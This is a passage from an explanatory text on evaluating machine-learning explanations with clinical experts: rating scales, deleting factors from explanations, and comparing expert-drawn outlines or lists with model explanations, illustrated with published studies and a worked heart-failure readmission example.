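Now suppose six physicians each rate both the paragraph and the list for clarity:

| Physician | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.67 |
| List | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |

Five of the six physicians score the paragraph higher, and the fourth physician gives both explanations a 3. But differences between physicians account for about 80% of the total squared variation in the 12 scores, while differences between the two explanations account for about 15%. The remaining 5% comes from neither.

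A researcher who ignores which physician gave which score will miss the difference between the explanations. A t-test that treats the two rows as separate groups gives p ≈ 0.21, because the spread among physicians is large relative to the one-point gap. A paired t-test, which uses each physician's own difference between the two explanations, gives p ≈ 0.01.

Assigning each explanation to different people can hide the gap or even reverse it. If only the strict physicians (4, 5 and 6) had rated the paragraph and only the lenient ones (1, 2 and 3) had rated the list, the paragraph's mean would have been 2.67 and the list's 3.67. The list would have looked one point clearer, although none of the six physicians scored it higher than the paragraph.

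When Domnich and colleagues grouped real participants by their pattern of scores, they also found lenient raters, who generally scored high, and strict raters, who generally scored low. Medical background (p = 0.016) and experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) differed between the groups, but age and education did not. They take this as a sign that experts are more demanding. However, they tested six characteristics, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

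The best protection is to have every expert rate every explanation, in random order. The analysis can then include a baseline for each expert, as the mixed-effects model for choices included a leaning for each physician. Experts often don't have time to rate every explanation, in which case the researcher should at least assign raters to explanations at random.

### One score for each quality

Rating each quality separately can show what kind of fault an explanation has. If a physician gave the list of factors a 4 for completeness but a 2 for clarity because of the billing code, the developers would know what to fix, which they would not know from a total of 6.

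*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for clinical explanations. Clinicians rate three of the items on four-step scales: domain relevance (whether the explanation suits the clinical task), coherence (whether it agrees with medical knowledge and reasoning) and actionability (whether a clinician could act on it). Brankovic and colleagues argue that these are distinct concepts, so the sum of their ratings has no clear meaning beyond a general impression of usability. They give the example of a long hospital stay, which indicates a higher risk of deterioration but gives the clinician nothing to act on.

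A physician might rate a heart-failure patient's three emergency admissions last year 4 for relevance, 4 for coherence and 1 for actionability, since nobody can undo them. Another factor might get a 3 on each. Both add up to 9, but only the second would help someone decide what to do next.

Brankovic and colleagues also advise researchers to involve several experts and to treat the answers as ordered categories, for example by reporting how many clinicians chose "not actionable". Holzinger and colleagues explain, in discussing their own scale, that averaging treats the steps between answers as equal, although the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be as wide as the next one.

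For these reasons, the CLIX-M ratings can't be used as a score for understandability. Coherence in particular is close to plausibility, and a faithful explanation that mentions the changed telephone number would probably be rated poorly on it. Several items about the same quality can still be added up, and a high alpha offers some support for doing so.

People can separate these qualities to some extent. In Domnich and colleagues' data, the scores for feasibility, consistency and trust largely moved together, while understandability formed a group almost by itself. But they measured understandability with the item "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well", which they included mainly to catch participants with poor English.

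### What pulls a score away from understanding

A rating scale measures how well experts think they understand an explanation, so it cannot show when they overestimate their understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The later journal version of their work, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), and Shymanski's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) both treat comprehension as something to measure separately.

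Experts may also give higher ratings to please others. A physician may feel pressure to rate an explanation generously if the developer is watching, or if the physician knows the hospital has already paid for the system. Anonymous forms and an outside researcher reduce this pressure.

Raters also apply different personal standards. One physician gives a 5 to any explanation without an obvious gap, while another keeps the 5 for explanations they would show to students. Vague wording makes these differences worse. The focus groups of Rossberg and colleagues objected to "reasonable" and "trust" because each person could read them differently, and the researchers reworded the items. Raters can bring their standards closer together by agreeing on a few scored examples beforehand.

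Agreement with the content is the hardest influence to remove from a rating. Three of the nine items in the categorical version of the Feature Understandability Scale cover whether the feature should be used, is important and is fair. A physician who knows exactly what a changed telephone number is, but thinks it is a poor reason to expect a readmission, may answer 5 to the six items on knowledge and 1 to the other three, for a total of 33 out of 45. The same physician may only half understand how the hospital sorts patients into frailty categories but strongly approve of using them, and answer 3 to the six items and 5 to the other three, which also totals 33. Rossberg and colleagues rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because they didn't consider this part of understanding, but the final scale includes an item on fairness.

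Ratings of overall satisfaction are even more likely to reflect something other than understandability. Domnich and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people believed the changes would have the promised effect.

### Clinicians rate three types of explanation

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) had 39 nurses and physicians rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five synthetic high-risk patients, with three explanations for each. The feature attribution gave weights to individual measurements, the counterfactual showed changes that would have taken the patient below the high-risk threshold, and the rule listed conditions that were enough to keep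 the patient above it.

After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Mean agreement that the explanation had increased their understanding of how the model made its predictions was 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. After adjustment for the order, the patient and the participants' characteristics, attributions scored 0.18 points higher than each of the other two types (standard error 0.07, p ≈ 0.01).

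Differences in how strictly participants rate cannot explain this difference, because everyone rated all three types and the analysis gave each participant a baseline. But the difference is small. The scale spans four points, individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, and all three means fall between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". The patient shown mattered about as much, with ratings 0.20 points lower for the third patient than for the first. In a closing questionnaire about each type in general, the means were 0.85, 0.64 and 0.53, and the differences were no longer significant, partly as expected because each participant gave one answer per type instead of five.

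The attributions also listed more features than the other two types of explanation, with five to seven compared with an average of just under four. Brown and colleagues had included the five strongest features in each attribution, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. Participants may have rated the attributions higher because they listed more features.

Participants also rated a separate statement about whether they understood the explanation itself. Attributions again scored higher, by 0.22 to 0.23 points. But participants' trust in clinical models before the study made more difference than the type of explanation did, as each additional point of trust was associated with a rating 0.34 points higher.

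Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions. Their study provides sound evidence that clinicians feel slightly better informed by attributions, and its sample is large for this field. But Brown and colleagues note that self-reports may not match objective measures.

### What "25 of 33" can bear

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understandability, 25 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results and two had negative results. These studies typically used ratings of clarity, though some used interpretation tasks or the System Usability Scale, which measures how easy software is to use.

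Much of the three-quarters result is not an effect in the strict sense, because twenty studies in the whole review had clinicians assess the explanations without a comparison condition. In such a study, a positive effect on understandability can only mean that the clinicians gave good scores. Nobody knows how they would have scored a prediction with no explanation, or a meaningless explanation.

The count also weights every study equally, regardless of size. The median study had ten clinicians, and the smallest had one. Ud Din and colleagues judged 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. A team that finds its explanations unclear will also probably improve them before publishing, which would skew the count further.

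Two of the studies had negative results. In one, ten radiologists found attribution maps of prostate scans hard to interpret. In the other, which had 28 clinicians and a low risk of bias, adding detail to the explanations made them less understandable.

The figure of 25 out of 33 suggests that clinicians who look at explanations of imaging models usually report finding them clear. It does not show that the clinicians understood the models, and one of the better studies found that 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their own comprehension.

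### Three physicians and 50 flawed explanations

If ratings track quality, explanations chosen to be good or bad should get different scores. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, November 2026) came close to testing this. Three physicians rated 50 explanations of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, scoring each explanation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Yu and colleagues had chosen ten explanations for each of five intended levels of quality, from "Excellent" down to "Poor" and "Boilerplate".

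The three physicians' ratings of clinical usefulness did follow the intended levels, at least at the extremes. The "Excellent" explanations averaged 3.30 and the "Boilerplate" ones 1.07. The ten "Poor" ones averaged 1.00, so all three physicians gave each of them the lowest possible score. Since the overall mean was 2.07, the 20 explanations in between must have averaged about 2.5.

However, the levels were unreliable. They were target values on an automatic quality metric, and the chosen explanations missed their targets. The "Poor" explanations scored highest on the metric (0.44, against 0.31 for the "Excellent" ones) because it gives higher scores to texts that name the patient's measurements, even if they are clinically wrong. Across all 50 explanations, the metric and the physicians' ratings of usefulness were essentially unrelated (r = −0.15, p = 0.31). The physicians also knew each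 patient's outcome and whether the model had been right, so they may have rated some explanations lower because the prediction was wrong.

One of the three physicians rated strictly, giving only 1s and 2s for clinical specificity. The three agreed least on that quality, with an intraclass correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical scores. They agreed much more on the explanations' faithfulness to the model, at 0.73, although Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians could not fully assess this without access to the model.

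The explanations also contained plain errors. Almost every one listed the patient's sodium level as raising the risk, whatever the level was. One template printed Fahrenheit temperatures with a Celsius label and described normal or low temperatures as "fever". The physicians may have noticed these errors, but they could also have given low scores simply because they disliked the formulaic text. They flagged safety concerns in 51% of their assessments, and the flagged cases scored hardly any lower for usefulness (2.01 against 2.15). Factual accuracy was not one of the seven qualities they rated. To find out whether a physician has spotted a false "fever", a researcher has to let the physician point to the word.

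## Deleting: removing the parts that do not help

An expert who crosses out part of an explanation shows the developers which part was at fault, something they can't tell from a low rating.

### What the expert sees and may remove

The researcher must first decide what counts as a part. In a feature attribution, a part is one input, such as a word in a document or a factor in the hospital's list. The physician sees the patient's record, the prediction and the five weighted factors. They can delete any factor but cannot reword it, change its weight or add a new one.

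An expert can delete a whole rule or only one of its conditions. For example, deleting the earlier bail rule about felony charges, missed court appearances and prior arrests leaves the defendants it covers to the other rules. Deleting only the condition about the arrest makes the rule cover more defendants, so what looks like a small simplification makes the rule harsher. The instructions have to state which kind of deletion the expert may make.

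Concepts that a model has learned from images have no names, so the expert needs to see examples. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, showed people the ten image patches that activated each concept most strongly and asked them to mark concepts that had nothing to do with the animal in the picture. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, have users help build the concepts instead. Their algorithm proposes features for a concept such as "anxiety" one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. A user might reject "other insomnia" even though including it would make the concept a better predictor. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this only with simulated users.

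The researcher also decides whether to ask for a reason with each deletion, and whether anyone will change the model afterwards.

### Measuring an explanation or correcting a model

An expert's deletions show how much of an explanation the expert accepts, so they can be used to evaluate the explanation without changing the model. Developers can also use the deletions to correct the model by removing the same parts from it. The success of that correction depends on how well the new model predicts new cases.

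Experts need to know whether deleting a factor changes the model or only the explanation. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers, who reviewed a model's sorting of emails into "hockey" and "baseball". Some participants could correct the labels or name the words that the model should use. The researchers never updated the model, but even participants who could give no feedback generally expected it to improve. Those who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement. A physician who crosses out a factor may likewise assume that the model will stop using it, and trust the next prediction too much.

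Automated deletion tests do not involve an expert. To measure faithfulness, a program removes an input, or replaces it with a neutral value, and checks whether the model's output changes. For the heart-failure patient, the program would replace the billing code with its average value. In a model that simply adds up its factors, a weight of +8 is faithful if the risk then falls from 54% to 46%, regardless of what a physician thinks of the code. These tests can miss inputs that matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found that a procedure that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

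### Three factors out of five

Suppose the physician crosses out the telephone number and the billing code. Three of the five factors remain, so the kept fraction is 3/5, or 60%. Counting each factor by the size of its weight gives almost the same result. If we ignore the minus sign, the five weights add up to 44 points and the remaining three add up to 27, which is 61% of the total. The two figures would differ more if the physician had removed only the emergency admissions, when the kept fraction would be 80% by number but 64% by weight.

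The kept fraction is a kind of precision because it is the share of listed factors that the expert accepts. It does not measure omissions. If the patient had stopped taking her heart medication and the list left this out, the kept fraction would still be 3/5. Recall does cover omissions, but it requires an explanation by the expert. A list containing only the emergency admissions factor would probably score 1/1, so developers could raise the score by showing fewer factors. This makes explanations of different lengths hard to compare by kept fraction.

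Inattention also inflates the kept fraction, because an expert who crosses out nothing gives the explanation a perfect score. To avoid counting blanks as approval, the researcher can ask experts to mark every factor "keep" or "remove". The researcher can also plant a factor from another patient to detect careless answers, as in comparison tasks.

The average number of factors that physicians delete does not show which factors they deleted. Two physicians can each keep three of the five factors and have only one in common. Counting how many physicians deleted each factor is more useful to the developers.

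Even when every physician keeps a factor, their agreement supports it less than it seems to, because they saw the factor's weight before they judged it. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) warn in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* that people who have seen statistics from the training data may reinforce its random patterns, so that the same data counts twice. They asked 48 participants how relevant words were to the sentiment of a text. The model predicted better when it accounted for what the participants had already learned from the data.

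### Four reasons for one deletion

A crossed-out factor does not show why the physician objected to it. At least four reasons are possible, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not understand this" | Billing code 7Q-114 | Replace the code with words |
| "This is medically irrelevant" | Changed telephone number | Check whether it really predicts readmission |
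| "This is redundant" | The same billing code, once the physician knows that it means a stay on the observation ward | Merge it with emergency admissions |
| "The model should not use this" | Lives with a partner | Consider removing it from the model |

Only the first reason is about understandability. If the physician found the code unclear and the telephone number irrelevant, four of the five factors were understandable, and the understandability score should be 4/5 instead of 3/5. To calculate this score, the researcher can list the four reasons as tick boxes next to each factor. Experts should be able to tick more than one, since a factor can be both unclear and irrelevant.

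The reasons experts give are not fully reliable either. A senior physician may find it easier to call a code irrelevant than to admit not knowing what it means. Relevance also depends on the expert's job. In interviews about a diabetes model in *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), one participant said that doctors who specialise in hormones might consider insulin important, but nurses do not. A panel of nurses might therefore delete a factor that specialists would keep.

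### Crowd workers clean up a text classifier

In an early deletion experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The experiment's model sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but partly by relying on words unrelated to either subject. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where such accidental patterns did not help, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

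Each worker saw ten messages, each with ten words that had influenced the model's decision, and marked the words to delete. Ten workers took part in the first round. The researchers retrained the model once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. Five people then reviewed each of the ten new models, which produced 50 models, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

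Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, though Ribeiro and colleagues show the later values only in a graph. A model they cleaned by hand reached 69.0% on the same pages, but its accuracy on the original test messages fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. Anyone who checked only those messages would have concluded that the deletions did harm.

When the researchers chose messages that together covered many of the model's important words, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were random. Accuracy also improved more with the chosen messages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

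The experiment shows that people without special training can improve a model when its faults are obvious. It doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group deleted words without seeing the explanations. Few models have faults as obvious as the use of "Posting". The changed telephone number looks just as irrelevant but is a real predictor.

### An agreeable explanation of an unchanged model

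People are bad at recognising useful factors that look odd. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested participants on words that predict positive or negative sentiment in ways most people would not expect. Without help, participants judged the direction correctly half the time. They got the direction right and also recognised that the model should treat the word as strong evidence in only a quarter of cases. Neither result was better than guessing. Participants did significantly better when they could see how often each word occurred with each label. A hospital could similarly show physicians the readmission rates of patients with and without a new telephone number before asking them to delete anything.

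The main objection to deletion tasks is that removing what looks odd makes an explanation more agreeable but less faithful, unless the model changes too. The three factors that the physician kept add up to +19 points, which would raise the patient's risk from the average of 18% to 37%, but the model still predicts 54%. The shorter list is easier to read and believe, but it leaves out 17 of the 36 points it is supposed to explain. If the developers programmed the system to omit whatever physicians tend to delete, its explanations would resemble the misleading bail rules of Lakkaraju and Bastani, which experts trusted because they left out race and gender.

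Developers can retrain the model without the deleted factors. A faithful explanation of the new model will then leave them out without hiding anything from the physician. But retraining affects every patient, including those for whom a deleted factor made sense. *Orbit* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who selected features for a model over-generalised from a single observation. A physician who deletes the telephone number because of one woman with heart failure may not be thinking of patients who depend on follow-up calls.

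### Deleted concepts can come back

Retraining also fails if the same information is still available to the model somewhere else. Enouen and Galhotra studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a set of concepts and then predict the label from those scores alone. Six computer science graduate students, rather than bird experts, did the deleting on models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, or cats from dogs. The background in the training images was a misleading clue, since waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of trees.

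The main measure was accuracy on the worst group, meaning the kind of image that a model handled least well, such as a waterbird on land. For each dataset, one model used image patches as concepts and another used words:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
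| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deletion and targeted retraining | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped the patch models slightly but harmed the word models. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this was because the word models had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in the patch models, so few remained to make up for the deleted ones.

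Ordinary retraining did not solve the problem, because the models learned from the same biased images. In one word model, the leading concepts for landbirds had included "forest" and "tree". After the deletions and ordinary retraining, both were gone, but the list now included "bamboo". The hospital's model could similarly replace a changed telephone number with a changed address.

Targeted retraining uses the deletions to reduce the bias in the training data. It first scores every training image for the deleted concepts. A second classifier then learns to tell the real combinations of scores and labels from combinations with shuffled labels, in which the background no longer predicts the bird. If η is the estimated probability that an image's combination comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

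u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird in a forest might have an η of 0.8, giving it a weight of 4, while a waterbird on a lake might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. Finally, the method mixes pictures of the deleted concepts into some images, mostly those with low weights, so that the background becomes a less useful clue.

This improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases, though the gains ranged from 5 to 26 percentage points. The largest gain was also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16 points in that model's results, and the model still misclassified almost half of its worst group. In the only medical test, on images of skin lesions, a language model, rather than a dermatologist, deleted the concepts. Targeted retraining raised the area under the ROC curve from 39.3 to 58.0, where 50 is chance level. Retraining can therefore partly meet the objection, provided it deals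 with the data as well as the deleted concepts.

Deletions can also change a model's behaviour without retraining. Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, used a model that finds objects in images from a verbal description. Six users, whose training the paper does not describe, started from "a jet plane" and tried to make the model better at finding fighter jets. They saw the ten concepts most related to the description and deselected irrelevant ones, such as "another" and "reminds". The software then subtracted the average of the deselected concepts, multiplied by 0.3, from the numbers representing the description.

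Mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.149 to 0.168 after one round and 0.175 after two, then fell to 0.174 after the third. A round could take as little as 5 to 10 seconds. But all six users unselected exactly the same concepts, so they produced only one result, for one type of target in 75 images. Some concepts came back in later rounds, and the users had to remove them again.

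The same users also typed in features for the software to subtract, but this was less reliable. One user subtracted "airline company logo", which made sense because fighter jets don't have one, but detection got worse. Kim, Karker and colleagues suggest that the model's numerical representation of a phrase may not capture exactly what the phrase means to a person.

### Nurses and physicians edit models

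In the quantitative part of their study, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked 70 people with experience of diabetes care to improve a model that predicts diabetes from eight variables. Most participants were under 30, and they had 15 minutes for the task. They could remove variables, exclude patients with extreme values or choose automatic repairs to the data, and the system retrained the model after each change. One group saw explanations of the model, another saw explanations of its training data, and a third saw both.

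Of the 18 participants who saw explanations of both the data and the model, 88.8% improved the model's accuracy. The paper gives 59.25% for the group that saw explanations of the data and 40% for the group that saw explanations of the model. These two figures are probably swapped, because 59.25% matches 16 of the 27 people in the model group but doesn't match any whole number of the 25 people in the data group.

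Some of the improvement may have been luck, because participants could try several changes and keep the version that scored highest on the same test data. The study also does not separate the effect of removing variables from the effects of other changes. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the model (p = 0.67), so there is no clear evidence that the group best at improving it understood it better.

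Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, did find better understanding, though among ordinary users. Their email program showed the words behind each prediction and let users add or remove words. Its users understood it 52% better than users of a conventional system understood theirs, but editing cannot explain the whole difference because the conventional system gave no explanations. Kulesza and colleagues also recommend that users be able to undo every change and see its effect, and that the system never disregard a correction, advice that applies equally to physicians.

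A study by Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, comes closest to the hospital example. Their model predicts whether a patient will need to return to intensive care, or will die, within three days of leaving it. It is a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each factor and adds them up:

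log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function f is a curve that a physician can look at, and the model can also include functions for pairs of factors. Because these functions are the model itself, deleting one changes both the explanation and the prediction, so the edited explanation stays faithful to the model.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected the curves after agreeing on what would count as a problem. For each curve, they first decided what it showed, then recorded any of these problems, and finally decided whether the problems justified removing it. This procedure distinguishes curves they could not read from curves they thought were wrong, which deletions alone would not do.

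The final model used 67 features. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.119, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Gradient boosting, a widely used opaque method, scored 0.123, and a version of the model with 80 curves had scored 0.130 before the inspection. The differences among these three scores are smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.02, so the deletions did not clearly reduce accuracy. The researchers had also excluded billing information before training, so the physicians did not have to interpret codes like 7Q-114.

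In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for editing the same kind of model. Users can delete the effect of a factor or reshape part of its curve. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy and keeps a history of edits. Users can record their reasons in that history, and they can undo any edit.

One physician used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The physician removed several dips in the risk curves that had no medical explanation, but kept an odd-looking plateau in the curve for breathing rate. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates and seldom need sepsis treatment, so the plateau probably reflected something real.

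The researchers and a physician also edited a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients over 100 about the same risk as patients 30 years younger, perhaps because there were so few of them. Raising their predicted risk lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004 but produced two false alarms among the 28 patients affected. Wang and colleagues do not report whether either edited model led to better care. Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a loan model. All gave its delete function the highest rating, but one worried that people could build whatever relationship they wanted into a model.

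The pneumonia model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because patients with asthma had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have turned these patients away. After the team deleted the effect, the model predicted average risk for patients with asthma. Their risk without the extra care may well be above average, but a physician would have to add something to the explanation to express this, since deleting is not enough.

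## Creating: experts write or draw their own explanation

Unlike deleting, creating lets the physician name a factor that the model's list leaves out, such as missed doses of heart medication.

### Forms and instructions

The form of an expert's explanation depends on the data. Experts highlight words in a text, outline a region of an image or draw a box around it, and list factors for a patient's record. They can also write a rationale in full sentences, which lets them say how two factors interact or how sure they are. Experts can also name a concept, as when a radiologist looks at ten image patches that all activate the same part of a model and might write "spiculated margin".

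An outline shows where an expert found the evidence but not what the evidence was. Two radiologists may outline the same patch of lung, one because it is too dense and the other because its edge is ragged. A written rationale would show the difference but is harder to score.

The instructions need careful wording, because "why?" can be answered in several ways. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) sorts the explanations that people have written for language research into proximal mechanism, evidence and procedure. For the heart-failure patient, "her heart cannot clear the fluid" would be a mechanism, "three emergency admissions" would be evidence, and "check past admissions first, then the kidneys" would be a procedure. Physicians who give different kinds of answer will seem to disagree, even if each would accept what the others wrote.

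One extra instruction can change the explanations people create. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked students to explain a rescue robot's route by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Twelve students had to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the outdated map and the current one. Ten others had to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly marked only the differences the teammate needed. A physician asked to "list everything relevant" will probably also write a longer list than one asked to "give the main reasons", and the length of the list affects the scores.

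### Writing before looking

The physician should hand in their list before seeing the model's, to avoid the kind of anchoring seen in *DECODE*. Seeing the model's list first may inflate the overlap between the two lists and make the physician less likely to think of factors that the model's list omits.

Even when researchers hide the model's explanation, experts still see its prediction. A physician who reads that the model predicts a 54% risk will look for reasons to expect the patient to return, even if they would have sent the patient home without hesitation. The reasons they list could justify the prediction but may not be their own. To get the physician's own reasons, a researcher can first ask for a risk estimate with reasons, and only then show the prediction and ask for an explanation of it.

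Once the first list is stored, the physician can look at the model's list and revise their own. The changes are worth recording separately, because an added factor may be one the physician had forgotten or one they included only because it was on the model's list. A short interview can help show which.

### Six factors against five

Suppose the physician lists six factors for the heart-failure patient:

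| Physician's factor | Match in the model's list |
|---|---|
| Three emergency admissions | Emergency admissions in the past year |
| Poor kidney function | Kidney function |
| Partner at home | Lives with a partner |
| Missed doses of heart medication | none |
| Swollen legs at discharge | none |
| A night on the observation ward | none |

If M is the set of factors in the model's explanation and E the set in the expert's, the usual scores are

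precision = |M ∩ E| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ E| / |E|

intersection over union (IoU) = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

The lists share three factors, out of five in the model's list and six in the physician's, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/6. The two lists name eight different factors in total, so the IoU is 3/8, or about 0.38. IoU is the strictest of the three measures because it counts extra factors in either list as errors.

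The last row of the table is wrongly counted as a mismatch. Billing code 7Q-114 stands for a stay on the observation ward, so the physician and the model named the same factor, but only someone who can read the code would notice. Counting this match raises precision to 4/5, recall to 4/6 and IoU to 4/7. A researcher who matches the lists by wording would mistake an unreadable label for a medical disagreement. Researchers also need to check whether each factor raises or lowers the predicted risk. For example, the physician might mention the patient's partner because caring for him exhausts her, while the model lowers her risk because she lives with him. Both lists would then include the partner, but with opposite effects on her risk.

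For images, the same formulas use pixel counts instead of factor counts. A heatmap has no edge, so the researcher picks a threshold and treats every pixel above it as part of the marked region. A low threshold produces a large region with good recall and poor precision. If the region covers all of the expert's outline but is four times as large, recall is 1 and the IoU is 0.25.

Automatic scores such as ROUGE compare free text, which has no predefined units, by counting the words or word sequences that two texts share. But the text with the higher score may not be the better one. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) built two systems that pick sentences from a long fact-checking report to explain its verdict. One system's sentences shared slightly more word pairs with the fact-checkers' own summaries (a ROUGE-2 score of 13.5 against 12.9),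 but human judges ranked the other system's explanations slightly higher for coverage and overall quality.

It is therefore safer to have experts judge how similar rationales are. Two experts who don't know which text came from the model can mark each reason in one text as present, absent or contradicted in the other. This turns the texts back into lists, so researchers can calculate precision and recall again.

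### Ten people outline 100 images

Mohseni and Ragan's 2018 benchmark is an early example of this approach. Ten people, none of them experts in any of the image categories, used a stylus on a tablet to outline part of each of 100 images. There were five images from each of 20 categories, such as animals and indoor objects. The participants had to mark the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. These are different requests, since a cat's face may be the most important area even if people could still recognise the cat without it. Mohseni and Ragan combined the ten outlines into a weighted mask, which gives a pixel more weight if more people included it.

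Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the words that revealed the topic in 100 messages from online groups on electronics and 100 from groups on medicine.

Mohseni and Ragan then tested LIME's explanations of an image classifier against the masks. Precision was 0.39 and recall 0.58, so most of what LIME highlighted lay outside the areas that people had marked. In a picture of a cat, for example, two of the highlighted patches were not on the cat. They took the low precision as a sign that LIME highlights irrelevant regions. But the classifier may have used the background, in which case highlighting it was correct.

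It is also hard to tell how bad 0.39 is, because the test didn't score randomly placed patches, or one participant's outlines against everyone else's, for comparison. These figures come only from the images and don't include the experts' work. A more recent benchmark, *Saliency-Bench*, applies the same idea to several annotated image datasets with a standard scoring procedure.

### Radiologists' outlines and heatmaps

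In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and their outlines served as the standard. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide a human comparison. Both groups knew which findings were present. Saporta and colleagues then measured how well the second group's outlines, and heatmaps from seven methods, overlapped with the standard.

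The best method, Grad-CAM, did about a quarter worse than the second group on average (26.6% in the preprint and 24.0% in the journal version). The gap varied widely between findings. In the preprint, Grad-CAM was 76% worse than the radiologists for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The model was excellent at detecting tubes and other devices, yet its heatmaps for them had an IoU of only 0.16. This may be partly because Grad-CAM calculates its map on a 14-by-14 grid and stretches it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so it cannot trace a thin tube.

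Saporta and colleagues therefore also used a hit rate, which counts a heatmap as correct if its hottest point lies inside the standard outline. One heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an IoU of only 0.08 but still counted as a hit. By this measure the heatmaps were 29% worse than the radiologists on average, so the coarse grid does not explain the whole gap.

Some overlap between a heatmap and an expert's outline is due to anatomy, because hearts are always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the hot region of each heatmap and then moving the box elsewhere, for example to the centre of the image. On an older set of X-rays, with a lenient criterion, a fixed box located every enlarged heart. On the images of Saporta and colleagues, two standard heatmap methods clearly beat the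 moved boxes for only two or three of the seven to ten findings the test could use. The three radiologists beat them for four to seven, so beating the boxes was difficult but possible. A heatmap may therefore overlap well with an expert's outline because of where a finding usually appears.

### Experts as a standard

All these scores treat the expert's explanation as the right answer, but experts can disagree. Saporta and colleagues' two groups of radiologists agreed best on enlarged hearts, with an IoU of only 0.72. Qiu compared the sizes of the two groups' outlines and found that the second group's areas were typically 68% as large as the first group's, although both groups had the same instructions. Even if every smaller outline had fitted entirely inside the larger one, the median IoU could not have exceeded 0.68.

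Boxes are even cruder. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) notes that radiologists' boxes often contain much normal tissue, with the disease in only a small part. Its training method penalises a model for heat outside the boxes but does not require the heat to fill them. This encourages precision but not recall, which is sensible when the expert's mark is too big.

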